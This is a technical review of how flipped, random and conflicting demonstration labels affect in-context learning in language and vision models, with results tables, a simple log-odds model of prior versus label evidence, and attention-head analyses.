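| Dataset | True-label, zero-shot | True-label, correct examples | True-label, flipped examples | Agreement with flipped label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 90.4 | 92.5 | 47.4 | 52.6 |
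| Film reviews (IMDB) | 92.4 | 93.7 | 48.4 | 51.6 |
| Hate speech (ETHOS) | 66.4 | 66.8 | 53.7 | 46.3 |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 69.2 | 64.6 | 44.7 | 55.3 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 40.6 | 78.4 | 71.6 | 28.4 |
| Entailment (SNLI) | 60.2 | 74.8 | 53.9 | 23.8 |
| Entailment (MNLI) | 60.9 | 77.6 | 58.9 | 27.0 |
| News topics (AG News) | 76.0 | 85.6 | 43.9 | 20.8 |

On SST-2, flipped examples reduced the model's true-label accuracy from 90.4% to about the level of guessing. Accuracy was 86.6% with one flipped demonstration, 76.4% with two, 68.6% with four and 47.4% with eight. By itself, the 52.6% agreement with the flipped labels at eight demonstrations is not good evidence that the model adopted the new rule. But accuracy was still falling steeply when the experiment stopped, at a quarter of the 32 demonstrations that Wei and colleagues had used. Every prompt also began by telling the model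 to classify the review's sentiment, an instruction that supported the prior over the examples.

Without instruction tuning, the same model followed flipped labels more often than the tuned version on four of the five two-class datasets, as the comparison of PaLM and Flan-PaLM would suggest. On SST-2, its accuracy fell from 90.5% with no demonstrations to 37.4% with eight flipped ones, so 62.6% of its answers followed the flipped rule. That is far from a perfect reversal, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that small models cannot flip their labels.

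A model can score low on the true labels without having learned the flip. On hate speech, the untuned model was right only 40.5% of the time with no demonstrations, so 59.5% of its answers already agreed with the flipped labels. With flipped demonstrations, 65.4% agreed, which looks stronger than the SST-2 result but is only 5.9 percentage points higher than with no demonstrations.

On the four-class news topic task, 35.3% of the tuned model's answers matched neither the true label nor the flipped one, so some of the lost accuracy came from confusion.

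QQP behaves much differently from the other datasets. It asks whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing, and without demonstrations the tuned model did worse than random guessing. Eight correct examples raised its accuracy by 37.8 points, and eight flipped ones still raised it by 31.0. Since every flipped label was wrong, something else in the demonstrations must have helped, perhaps by showing the model how to read the task or by correcting a bias towards one answer. This fits Min and colleagues' account of why demonstrations work even with bad labels.

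A user who had flipped the labels on purpose would consider the same answers a failure, because agreement with the flipped rule fell from 59.4% with no examples to 28.4% with eight. On SST-2, by contrast, flipped examples lowered the score by 43.0 points for the first user and raised it by the same amount for the second.

### Learning a flip when there is little prior to overcome

Very small models can also appear to learn flipped labels easily, for a less impressive reason. Wang, Tse and Zhu compared seven models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights. Three are transformers, the usual design for language models, in which each position in the text can draw directly on earlier positions. Two are state-space models, which carry earlier text forward in a running summary, and two are hybrids of both designs. On 16 datasets, Wang, Tse and Zhu flipped the labels of the demonstrations and scored the answers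 by the flipped rule. They conclude that every model learned the new rule from context. Here are macro-F1 scores for one or two models of each design:

| Model | Ordinary, no examples | Ordinary, 32 examples | Flipped, no examples | Flipped, 32 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B (transformer) | 33.8 | 49.3 | 37.7 | 44.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B (transformer) | 27.7 | 38.8 | 38.5 | 46.5 |
| Zamba2-1.2B (hybrid) | 34.5 | 36.2 | 34.4 | 41.6 |
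| Mamba-1.4B (state-space) | 34.6 | 36.6 | 35.2 | 42.6 |
| Mamba2-1.3B (state-space) | 34.1 | 34.9 | 35.8 | 41.3 |

All seven models gained 5.5 to 9.2 points from flipped examples. The models in the last three rows gained much more from flipped examples than from correct ones. So learning a flipped rule does not seem to depend on the transformer design.

The results show that these models learned from the labels, but they give little reason to think that a 1-billion-parameter model would reverse an answer it was confident about. Before seeing any examples, six of the seven models scored higher against the flipped answers than against the true ones. With 32 examples, six of the seven also scored higher on the flipped task than on the ordinary one. A model with a useful prior should show the opposite pattern, so these models apparently knew too little about the tasks for the flipped labels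 to contradict much.

### Correct examples against a wrong prior

In the experiments so far, the prior was usually right and the examples were wrong. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests correct examples against a wrong prior. Vision-language models answer questions about images, but they often rely on what they know about an object instead of what the picture shows. For example, a model may say that a peacock has two legs when the picture shows three. Wang, Wu and colleagues edited images to create such conflicts in five tasks: counting legs, naming colours, identifying the shapes of road signs, judging which way an object faces, and locating one object relative to another. The examples in the prompt all had correct answers and, where possible, included both ordinary and edited images.

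With 16 demonstrations, accuracy on the edited images rose by 27.2 points for the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL and by 15.1 points for the 32-billion version. On ordinary images, it rose by 2.9 points for the 235-billion version and fell by 1.6 points for the 32-billion version. If the models had only learned the answer format from the demonstrations, accuracy should have improved on both kinds of image, since even the 32-billion version started at 86.9% on ordinary images and had room to improve. Smaller versions gained less on the edited images, and shuffling the labels in their demonstrations made little difference.

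Anyone who tested the 32-billion-parameter model only on ordinary images would have concluded that demonstrations were slightly harmful. Clean tests can therefore understate the value of a strategy that helps when the data contradict the model's prior, whereas the usual worry is that they overstate a strategy's value.

Wang, Wu and colleagues also tested whether the prior caused the errors. Without giving demonstrations, they blocked the model from using the parts of its image representation that stood for the familiar object, such as "peacock". For Qwen3-VL 32B, this raised accuracy by 14.2 points in counting and 15.0 in naming colours, and it helped more than blocking the same number of randomly chosen parts. Demonstrations similarly shifted the model's attention away from those parts and towards the ones that showed the answer, such as the legs. The model evidently had the information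 about the legs, but its knowledge of peacocks influenced the answer more.

Examples helped much less when the model lacked the skill. The gains were smaller for animals with four or five legs than for those with fewer. When the model counted 8 to 16 plain shapes, where no prior interfered, examples helped for some numbers and hurt for others.

This experiment is less demanding for a model than following flipped labels. The examples point to an ability the model already has, and using it gives the right answer. With flipped labels, the model must judge the input correctly and then give the opposite answer. Success with counterfactual images therefore does not imply that the same models would follow flipped labels.

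### Changing the weights instead of the prompt

Training a model on flipped examples may establish the flipped rule when putting them in the prompt does not. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways to use the same small set of labelled examples: putting them in the prompt, adjusting the model's weights with them (fine-tuning), and doing both. In the combined method, each training prompt contains several worked examples followed by a new one, and the model learns to predict the answers. It also receives examples in the prompt when it is tested.

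One of their tasks, called Navigate, lists walking directions and asks whether they lead back to the starting point. In the flipped version, the model must answer "No" when they do and "Yes" when they don't. Gemma-2 27B did poorly on the flipped version when it only had examples in the prompt. Both kinds of fine-tuning did much better, especially fine-tuning combined with prompting. On the 23 ordinary tasks that Bornschein and colleagues tested with the same model and 30 examples, prompting averaged 64.6%, fine-tuning 62.6% and the combination 72.3%. Comparing one task with an average of 23 is loose, but it shows that prompting and plain fine-tuning can perform about equally well on average with ordinary labels and still differ widely on a redefined task.

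With fewer than ten flipped examples, plain fine-tuning also appeared to beat the methods that used a prompt. Bornschein and colleagues explain that the fine-tuned model was closer to guessing. The prompted models could solve the puzzle but had not yet learned to reverse the answer, so their correct solutions counted as wrong under the flipped labels.

A different kind of training produced an even clearer separation in models that process speech. In *Definition-Guided In-Context Learning for Zero-Shot Spoken Language Understanding*, Agrawal and Ganapathy (2026) gave models a written definition of each category and no demonstrations. They then swapped the category names among the definitions, so that "happy", for example, might come with the definition of sadness. A model that used the definitions would answer "happy" for a sad voice.

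They trained Audio Flamingo 3, a model with about 8 billion weights, in several ways on three tasks and tested it on four others. Instruction tuning used the ordinary names. Symbol tuning used arbitrary symbols and examples, without definitions. Agrawal and Ganapathy's own method used definitions, and assigned either arbitrary symbols or shuffled category names to them afresh for each training example. These are the average macro-F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

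| Training | Ordinary names | Swapped names |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 0.630 | 0.105 |
| Instruction tuning | 0.772 | 0.165 |
| Symbol tuning | 0.692 | 0.326 |
| Definitions with arbitrary symbols | 0.766 | 0.522 |
| Definitions with shuffled names | 0.780 | 0.784 |

With ordinary label names, the instruction-tuned model and the model trained with definitions and arbitrary symbols both scored about 0.77. When the names were swapped, the instruction-tuned model kept 21% of its score and the other kept 68%. The instruction-tuned model also had definitions in its prompts throughout, but the familiar names were enough to give the answer, so training did little to make it use the definitions. The model trained with shuffled names lost none of its score. It had been trained on exactly this kind of swap, though on other tasks, so its score is better read as an upper limit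 than as a fair comparison.

The new training lowers some models' scores with ordinary names. On Qwen2-Audio, a second speech model, that score was 0.723 after plain instruction tuning, but 0.633 after training with arbitrary symbols and 0.667 after training with shuffled names. Someone who never redefines categories would do better with plain instruction tuning on that model.

These models learned to follow definitions, but that skill did not carry over to examples. When Agrawal and Ganapathy tested the model trained with arbitrary symbols on new symbols, it scored 0.663 with definitions alone, but only 0.336 with one demonstration per category and no definitions. Its success with swapped definitions therefore does not predict how it would respond to demonstrations with flipped labels.

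## Why can the same strategy help with correct labels and hurt with wrong ones?

A prompting strategy can raise accuracy by bringing out what the model learned in training, by making the task and its possible answers clearer, or by making the model rely more on the labels in the prompt. When the labels are correct, these effects look similar because each pushes the model towards the true answer. A simple formula shows how the effects differ when the labels are wrong. Its numbers are invented, and it only partly describes real models.

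### Prior, format and labels

The formula uses log-odds. If the true answer has probability p, its log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)). Log-odds of 0 mean a probability of 50%, 1 means 73% and 3 means 95%, and a negative value means that the wrong answer is more likely. Log-odds are convenient because separate pieces of evidence simply add up. For a task with two classes,

log-odds of the true answer = a + f + w · s.

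Here a is the prior, f is the help the model gets from the format and the label names regardless of which label goes with which text, and w is the weight of a single demonstrated label. s is the number of correct demonstrations minus the number of wrong ones. With four demonstrations, s is 4 if all the labels are correct, 0 if half are wrong and −4 if all are flipped.

Suppose a = 1, f = 0 and w = 0.5. One strategy doubles w, so that each label counts for more. Another adds 1 to a or to f. These are the resulting probabilities:

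| | True answer, correct labels | True answer, half wrong | True answer, flipped | Demonstrated answer, flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No strategy | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| w raised to 1 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| a or f raised by 1 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The two strategies give almost the same result with correct labels (0.99 and 0.98) but have opposite effects with flipped labels. Raising w lowers the true answer from 0.27 to 0.05 and raises the flipped answer from 0.73 to 0.95. This hurts a user who wants true answers and helps a user who has redefined the task. Raising a or f helps the first user and hurts the second.

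When only some labels are wrong, a higher w still helps under this formula if correct labels outnumber wrong ones, and it hurts only if wrong labels are in the majority. A few wrong labels need not even reduce the gain. With one wrong label in four, s is 2, and doubling w raises the probability of the true answer from 0.88 to 0.95. This 7-point gain is larger than the 4-point gain with all labels correct, where there was little room left to improve.

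Random labels differ slightly from labels of which exactly half are wrong, because four coin tosses sometimes produce three or four wrong labels and sometimes three or four correct ones. Averaged over all possible tosses, doubling w lowers the probability of the true answer from 0.70 to 0.64. The probability falls more for prompts with mostly wrong labels than it rises for prompts with mostly correct ones, because it was already close to 1 for the latter.

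Accuracy can stay the same when probabilities shift in this way, as it sometimes did with random labels. For example, suppose four queries have priors of 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, and the prompt contains four flipped demonstrations. At w = 0.5, the labels subtract 2 from each prior, which leaves two answers right. At w = 1, they subtract 4, and all four answers are wrong. With correct labels, every answer is right at both values of w. A researcher who measured only accuracy with correct labels would find that raising w from 0.5 to 1 had no effect, although it lowers accuracy by 50 points with flipped labels.

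### Which changes to a prompt move which term

A sentence that names the task in ordinary words mostly raises *a*. Instruction tuning apparently does too, though it is training rather than prompting. The resulting gains should persist with wrong labels if the user wants true answers, but the higher *a* should interfere if the user has redefined the task.

The format term has more mixed effects. Part of it helps the model recognise a familiar task and use what it already knows, which favours the true answer. Min and colleagues found this kind of help when random labels from the real label set worked better than random English words. Another part only gets the model to answer with one of the allowed labels, which helps whether answers are scored against the true labels or the demonstrated rule. Suppose a fifth of a model's answers are not valid labels, and the rest are split as in the first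 row of the table. With flipped labels, 22% of all answers are true and 58% follow the demonstrated rule. If better formatting makes every answer valid, these figures rise to 27% and 73%.

*Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?* (2024) measures this part directly. It sorts each answer, with and without demonstrations, into one of three groups: outside the set of labels, a recognisable label in the wrong form, or a label in the right form. It then counts how many right answers came from moves into the last group. The remaining part is "discrimination", the number of properly formed answers that changed from wrong to right, minus the number that changed from right to wrong, divided by the number of queries. The gains from keeping to the set of labels and using the right form should carry over to wrong labels reasonably well. Discrimination may not, since it could come from the model's prior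 or from the labels in the demonstrations, and the count does not separate the two.

The clearest case of a higher w comes from training. *Watch and Learn* (2026) trains models to answer questions about images in a way that requires them to use the demonstrations. Shuffling the answers among the demonstrations lowered the trained models' scores by 33 to 52 points, and the untrained model's score by much less. When the demonstrations showed a different rule from the one the query needed, models trained with the paper's own method followed the demonstrated rule.

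Model size may have a similar effect. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) analyses simplified models on linear regression and on parity, the task of telling whether a count is odd or even. In this theory, larger models use more features of the examples, including noisy ones, so wrong labels disturb them more. The difference appears only when both the training data and the examples in the prompt are noisy; otherwise, large and small models are equally robust. Size would then be another factor whose harm doesn't show in tests with correct labels, though the theory concerns much simpler systems than a commercial language model.

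### Splitting a measured gain

The formula also suggests how to split a gain that someone has measured. Write Δa, Δf and Δw for the changes that a strategy makes to the three terms, with k demonstrations in the prompt. In log-odds, its gain is

Δa + Δf + k · Δw with correct labels, and
Δa + Δf − k · Δw with flipped ones.

Half the sum of a strategy's gains with correct and flipped labels is the label-independent part of its effect, Δa, and half the difference is the label-dependent part. For example, a strategy that gains 3 with correct labels and loses 1 with flipped ones has a label-independent part of 1 and a label-dependent part of 2. If the strategy can also be used in a zero-shot prompt, as an added instruction can, testing it there measures Δa alone.

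Adding demonstrations also changes the prompt, so the same calculation applies to the earlier results for LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct with eight demonstrations. On the duplicate-question task, its true-label accuracy was 40.6% with no examples, 78.4% with correct ones and 71.6% with flipped ones. The corresponding log-odds are −0.38, 1.29 and 0.92. The gains over no examples are 1.67 and 1.31, so format accounts for about 1.49 (their average) and the labels for only 0.18 (half their difference).

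On film reviews the sums give something odd. Accuracy went from 90.4% to 92.5% with correct examples and to 47.4% with flipped ones, which makes the label part 1.31 and the format part −1.04. It is hard to see why the format of a few film reviews should do so much harm. More likely, a flipped label moves the model further than a correct one. A correct label on an easy review only repeats what the prior already implied, while a flipped label contradicts it. In that case w is not a single number, and a strategy that makes labels count for more can do little good with correct labels and a lot of damage with flipped ones. (Accuracy is only a rough stand-in for probability here, since queries differ in difficulty.)

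### How well addition fits

Several researchers have proposed similar formulas for real models. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Dalal and Misra (2024) treat the text in a prompt as evidence that updates a prior from training, and apply this to flipped and unrelated labels. In their simplest case, the prior acts like imaginary earlier examples. If it counts as eight examples of one label and two of another, six real examples of the second label make the totals equal.

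Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, fitted an additive formula to measurements. For N examples that all show the same behaviour, the log-odds of that behaviour are

prior + steering + γ · N^(1 − α).

Steering adds a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal state and pushes it towards the behaviour whatever the prompt contains. It acts like a change in the prior. The constants γ and α describe how fast the examples add up, and an α above zero means each new example adds less than the one before. If α were 0.5, the evidence would grow with the square root of the number of examples, and a prior twice as strong would take four times as many examples to overcome.

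Most of the tests used Llama-3.1-8B and up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers that fit a certain personality, such as a narcissistic one. Predicted and measured probabilities had a correlation of 0.98 on data held out from the fitting. Bigelow and colleagues also tested financial news with its three sentiment labels switched around. The correlation was 0.96, and the model needed many more examples to adopt the switched labels than to take on a personality.

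This is good evidence that priors and examples combine roughly by addition. It is weaker evidence about mistakes, because no prompt mixed correct and wrong labels. The experiments therefore could not show whether one cancels the other.

Bodner did test mixtures, using a formula that adds each option's prior to a count of the examples with its label, giving more weight to more similar examples. Bodner fitted four numbers in the formula to early experiments with a commercial model called Jev, then applied them unchanged to later ones. When all three correct examples in a prompt received wrong labels, the formula predicted 48.2% accuracy, and the measured accuracy was 54.1%. The formula also correctly predicted that a wrong label does more harm than a missing example. In the terms used above, deleting a correct example lowers s by one, while mislabelling it lowers s by two.

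The prior also mattered, as expected. When 30% of the labels in the pool were wrong, Jev lost 15.5 points on texts where it had been unsure without examples, and 5.3 points on texts where it had given one option a probability above 80%. But the formula accounted for only about half of the extra harm when the wrong labels were all the same rival, and its predictions for individual datasets were off by 14 to 30 points. Bodner thinks the evidence for a rival grows faster than a simple sum would.

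### Where wrong labels act inside a model

If the prior and the labels contribute separately to the answer, it may be possible to find them in different parts of a model. A transformer processes text in a stack of layers, each containing attention heads that carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) looked for the layers and heads through which wrong labels affect the answer. They tested 11 models on 14 text classification datasets, with up to 40 demonstrations whose labels were correct, random, half correct or flipped, and scored the answers by the true labels.

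With 40 demonstrations, GPT-J's accuracy was 28 points lower with flipped labels than with correct ones, 15 points lower with random labels, and 12 points lower when half the labels were correct. Making half the labels wrong therefore did about half the damage, as we would expect if the effects of wrong labels add up. On datasets with three or more classes, GPT-J also chose the flipped label about twice as often after 40 demonstrations as it had at the start, so it was learning the false rule and not just becoming confused.

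Halawi and colleagues then read off a prediction after each layer by treating the model's internal state there as if it were the final one. In the early layers, accuracy was similar with correct and wrong demonstrations. After a certain depth, which they call the critical layer, accuracy rose with correct demonstrations and fell with wrong ones. In GPT-J, the two began to diverge between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. With flipped labels, GPT-J gave better answers on all but one dataset when it was stopped after layer 16 than when all its layers were run.

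The early layers' predictions seem to depend largely on the model's prior. When Halawi and colleagues replaced "positive" and "negative" with A and B, for which a model has no useful prior, those predictions were no more accurate than chance.

The damage in the later layers came mainly from attention heads. This table gives average accuracy in percent before and after Halawi and colleagues disabled all the heads beyond a certain layer:

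| Model | Flipped labels, intact | Flipped labels, late heads off | Correct labels, intact | Correct labels, late heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0 | 46.1 | 54.2 | 54.1 |
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.6 | 65.5 | 64.5 |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 44.4 | 61.7 | 60.9 |

Disabling attention heads is not a prompting strategy, but it also shows how testing only with correct labels can miss a benefit. In GPT-J, it raised accuracy by about 10 points with flipped labels and lowered it by about 1 point with correct ones, a drop within the margin of error. It did not improve accuracy in GPT-NeoX.

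Halawi and colleagues also identified five attention heads in GPT-J that attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the query and make those labels more likely as answers. If the query is "beet" and earlier vegetables are labelled "sport", the heads make "sport" a more likely answer. Halawi and colleagues found these heads using a toy task about plants, sports and animals, then removed them and tested the model on the 14 real datasets. The gap in accuracy between correct and flipped demonstrations shrank by 38.9% on average, while accuracy with correct demonstrations fell only slightly. With half the labels flipped, the gap shrank by 15.1%. Removing five randomly chosen heads barely helped.

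More than half of the gap remained, so other components must contribute. Similarly, in the models that collapsed when every demonstration had the same label, Liu found that certain heads were enough to promote the demonstrated label, but the effect did not depend on them. This suggests that many parts of the model contribute to it.

*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that one can always switch off the harmful use of labels and keep the helpful one. The study looked for two kinds of attention heads in newer models, including Llama 3 and Qwen. Recognition heads push the model towards the set of labels in the prompt, and mapping heads push it towards one label over the others. On average over seven datasets, with eight correct demonstrations, removing the top 3% of recognition heads cut the share of valid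 answers from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the same number of mapping heads lowered accuracy by about 30% but left most answers valid.

When Yang and colleagues flipped the labels, removing the mapping heads raised accuracy instead. The formula predicts this for w, because whatever carries the label evidence helps when the labels are correct and harms when they are wrong. Removing GPT-J's late heads did unusually little harm. The difference may be partly due to how the two groups chose their heads. Halawi and colleagues selected heads that attend to same-class labels in wrong demonstrations, while Yang and colleagues selected heads for how strongly they favour the correct label, so removing those was bound to hurt when the labels were correct.

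The two studies also differ on the order of events. Halawi and colleagues found that the correctness of the labels matters only in later layers, but Yang and colleagues found mapping heads in earlier layers than recognition heads. It is therefore too simple to say that the model first recognises the task and then reads the labels.

### One wrong example among eight

The formula predicts that the model will favor the true answer when a large majority of the labels are correct. If w is 1 and the model has no prior, eight correct demonstrations give the true answer log-odds of 8. Making one of the eight labels wrong lowers the log-odds to 6, which still gives the true answer a probability above 99.7%.

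Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, tested this on two tasks where a model has to infer the rule from examples in the prompt. In one, a question mark stands for addition, subtraction or multiplication. The prompt might show 8 ? 6 = 14, 3 ? 5 = 8, 7 ? 2 = 5 and 9 ? 4 = 13, then ask for 6 ? 3. Three of the examples are additions and one is a subtraction, so the majority answer is 9. In the other task, the model learns what invented words mean from examples, such as a made-up phrase translated as "purple sheep". Without examples, the four Qwen3 and Llama models were right 32% to 42% of the time on the first task, about the same as guessing among the three operators, and 3% to 8% on the second. When all the examples were correct, the models mostly did well, and Qwen3-4B solved at least 99% of each task.

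Jiao and colleagues then corrupted a single demonstration out of four, six or eight. Accuracy fell by 16 points on average and by 58 in the worst case, on the operator task. It still fell when seven of the eight demonstrations were correct.

No value of w makes the formula produce a loss of 58 points. If w is large, one wrong label has little effect, and if w is small, the model is already unsure with clean examples. Between these extremes, with no prior, one wrong label can cause a loss of at most 15 points with four demonstrations, 9 with six and 6 with eight. With three operators to choose from instead of two, these limits rise by only about a point.

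When the corruption turned a right answer into a wrong one on the operator task, the new answer followed the corrupted example's operator 81% of the time for Qwen3-4B and 71% for Llama-3.2-3B. A model choosing at random between the two wrong operators would match the corrupted one 50% of the time, so these results are evidence of copying, though weaker evidence than the 81% figure suggests by itself.

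Some of the misfit comes from assuming that all demonstrations have the same weight. In these tests, the damage depended on the corrupted example's position, although every example was equally informative. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *From Compression to Expansion*, likewise found that a wrong example near the end of the prompt did more harm than one near the beginning, because later correct examples partly offset an early error. Even if each position had its own weight, a wrong example could determine the answer only if it outweighed all the correct ones combined, and at most one position in a given prompt can have that much weight.

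Jiang and colleagues also have a result that fits counting rather well. They used simple tasks, such as giving the next letter of the alphabet or the first item of a list, usually with 15 demonstrations. Performance hardly changed until about 40% of the examples were wrong, and then fell quickly. At 40%, nine of the 15 examples are correct and six are wrong, so correct examples are still the majority.

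The two results may differ because the mistakes suggest a rule of their own in one case but not the other. At the highest noise level in the letter and list tasks, outputs had no connection to inputs, so the wrong examples probably did not fit any single alternative rule. In the operator task, the single wrong example fits subtraction perfectly. The prompt also asks for one operator that explains the examples, and no operator explains them all once they conflict. A formula that counts labels treats the conflicting example as noise, but the prompt includes no warning to expect noise. This explanation is a guess, since the models and tasks differ in other ways too.

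Measurements inside the models support the idea of two competing rules. Jiao and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect each operator in a model's internal state. When one example was corrupted, the classifiers detected both the majority operator and the corrupted one from the early and middle layers onwards. In the last layer, corrupting one of four examples lowered the correct operator's probability from 0.53 to 0.39 and raised the corrupted operator's from 0 to 0.22. The corrupted operator thus had 36% of the two operators' combined probability, although it appeared in only a quarter of the examples.

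Jiao and colleagues traced part of this to two groups of attention heads. Those in the early and middle layers attend heavily to certain positions, and their output changes a lot when the example there is wrong. Those in the late layers reduce their support for the correct rule. Disabling five to ten heads of one kind improved performance on corrupted prompts by up to 11% in relative terms, while disabling random heads made it worse. But the improvement never exceeded 2% for Qwen3-4B, so these heads explain little of why that model followed the corrupted operator so often.

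According to the formula, any strategy that makes a model rely more on its demonstrations switches from helping to hurting when 50% of the labels are wrong. But if a single plausible mistake can outweigh seven correct examples, the strategy could start to hurt at a much lower rate of wrong labels, including rates that are common in published datasets.

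## Do more examples, or more similar ones, still pay when some labels are wrong?

Adding demonstrations and choosing ones close to the query both give a model more evidence. Both strategies often stop helping before 50% of the labels are wrong, the threshold expected if the model simply added up the evidence. The kind of labelling error matters about as much as the number of errors.

### A first test, with written answers

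In *On the Noise Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Generation*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested Llama2-7B on six tasks in which the model writes its own answer: two general-knowledge quizzes, two reading comprehension tests and two coding tasks (database queries and Linux commands). They replaced 20%, 40% or 60% of the answers in the example pool with wrong ones, which were either unrelated (taken from a different task) or related (plausible mistakes written by GPT-4).

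Demonstrations were chosen at random, by similarity to the query, or by DPP, a method that also selects for variety. One illustration in the paper shows why similarity is risky. The query asks for the smallest structural and functional unit of living things, and the demonstration asks for the smallest unit of an organ. The model gives the same answer as the demonstration, whether that is "Cells", "Earth" or "tissues".

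The table shows averages of the scores Gao and colleagues published for the six tasks. The second column is the gain from choosing similar examples instead of random ones, and the third is the gain from showing eight similar examples instead of two. The averages are rough because they combine exact-match scores from four tasks with scores for overlap with a reference answer from the two code tasks.

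| Wrong answers in the pool | Similar minus random | Eight minus two |
|---|---|---|
| None | +6.7 | +7.6 |
| 20%, related | +5.7 | +5.8 |
| 40%, related | +4.0 | +3.5 |
| 60%, related | +2.8 | −0.5 |
| 20%, unrelated | +3.1 | +0.7 |
| 40%, unrelated | +2.7 | −7.1 |
| 60%, unrelated | +1.0 | −11.3 |

Gao and colleagues conclude that noise cancels the advantage of using similar examples, and that eight examples mostly do worse than two. Their results support this for unrelated wrong answers at the higher noise rates. With related wrong answers, which they consider more realistic, using similar examples and using more examples both still helped at 40% noise, though about half as much as with a clean pool.

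Part of the drop may occur because longer prompts are more likely to contain a wrong answer. When 40% of the answers are wrong, two demonstrations are both correct in 36% of prompts, but eight are all correct in fewer than 2%. One absurd answer may be enough to suggest to the model that answers needn't fit their questions. A related mistake such as "tissues" wouldn't suggest this, because it is still the right sort of answer.

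On the database task, similar examples did better when the answers were clean (44.2 against 28.0) but worse when 60% were unrelated (10.0 against 14.1). On the two code tasks, Llama2-7B averaged 7.5 without any examples. With eight similar examples, it averaged 6.1 when 60% of the pool had unrelated answers, but 31.6 when 60% had related mistakes. So a user with a badly flawed pool of plausible code would still have done much better with examples than without.

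Gao and colleagues also ran a smaller classification test with GPT-Neo, on film reviews and news topics. Label noise barely affected accuracy when they chose demonstrations at random, but lowered it considerably when they chose demonstrations similar to the query. This helps explain why Min and colleagues, who also used random demonstrations, saw so little effect from random labels. A randomly chosen review has little to do with the query, so the model is less likely to copy its label.

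### Retrieval for a model that only picks options

Llama2-7B is old, and the largest set of measurements on newer models comes from Bodner in November 2026. Bodner tested typed decision models, which give a probability to each option on a fixed list and are typically used to route support tickets or flag messages. Most of the experiments used TypeSafe's Jev 1.13.

The pool stays on the user's computer, and Jev receives only the examples that a program there selects for each new text. The program finds the 20 most similar texts in the pool, keeps at most three per label, and writes them into the descriptions of the matching options.

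Bodner illustrates this with the message "Top up on my Google Pay isn't working." Without examples, Jev chose "top up failed" with a probability of 68%. Adding three similar messages under the correct option, "Apple Pay or Google Pay", raised that option's probability to 99%. When the same three messages appeared under wrong options, Jev chose "pending top up" with a probability of 82%, and the correct option fell to 1%. Bodner drew this case at random from the 55 of 800 requests that followed the same pattern, so it shows the mechanism and not the usual outcome.

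With 100 labelled texts per class in the pool, retrieved examples raised Jev's accuracy by an average of 7.7 points over a prompt with no examples. The average covers three datasets: requests to a virtual assistant, contract clauses, and queries that each call for a particular software tool. Changes of wording, such as adding a persona or a polite opening, changed accuracy by no more than 2 points.

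Part of the gain came from the labels rather than the similar texts. Bodner replaced the retrieved texts with random ones that carried the same labels. On the assistant requests and contract clauses, these random examples still gained 3.1 points, compared with 4.7 for the retrieved ones. In earlier tests on other items, they kept between 20% and 61% of the gain. Mishra and colleagues similarly found that a simple vote among retrieved labels recovered most of the benefit. Retrieval therefore works partly by giving the model a shortlist of likely answers, and a wrong label puts a wrong answer on that list.

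### How much noise it takes

Bodner then gave wrong labels to 10%, 30% or 50% of the pool. Random errors could be any other label, while confusable errors came from the three classes most similar to the true one. The table shows, in percentage points, how much accuracy fell compared with a clean pool and how much gain remained over using no examples.

| Wrong labels | Datasets | Lost, random | Lost, confusable | Gain left, random | Gain left, confusable |
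|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | two | 1.4 | 1.8 | +8.5 | +8.1 |
| 30% | three | 3.9 | 7.0 | +3.8 | +0.7 |
| 50% | two | 10.2 | 19.3 | −0.3 | −9.4 |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because only the middle one includes contract clauses, where examples help less and wrong labels also hurt less. In Bodner's results for the other two datasets, 30% confusable noise lowered the score by 8.7 points. The gain over no examples fell from 9.9 points with a clean pool to 8.1 at 10% noise, 1.2 at 30% and −9.4 at 50%. A straight line between the last two values puts the break-even point at about 32% noise, compared with close to 50% for random mistakes.

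Across the three datasets together, the remaining gain at 30% confusable noise was 0.7 points, with a 90% interval from −1.5 to +2.9, so Bodner says only that a benefit was no longer shown. The effect also differed between datasets. In the same separate results, examples from the noisy pool lowered accuracy by about 2 points on the assistant requests and raised it by about 4.5 points on the tool queries, where Jev had been least accurate without help.

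Plausible mistakes did more harm than implausible ones for Jev, but less for Llama2-7B. These results are compatible because in Gao and colleagues' tasks, an unrelated answer also misleads the model about what an answer should look like. In Bodner's tasks, every wrong label is still one of the allowed options, so neither kind of mistake misleads the model about the format. Plausible mistakes do more harm there because they favour an option that was already plausible.

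Six other decision models were tested on a clean pool and on one with 30% confusable noise. The last column is the sum of the previous two.

| Model | Gain, clean pool | Effect of noise | Gain, noisy pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | +7.7 | −7.0 | +0.7 |
| OpenAI Decisions | +7.2 | −7.0 | +0.2 |
| Kev-4B | +5.6 | −20.2 | −14.5 |
| Perplexity Decider | +4.0 | −4.4 | −0.4 |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | +3.2 | −10.7 | −7.5 |
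| Liquid d1-ultra | +1.1 | −29.0 | −27.9 |
| Perplexity Decider Flash | −14.5 | −4.5 | −19.1 |

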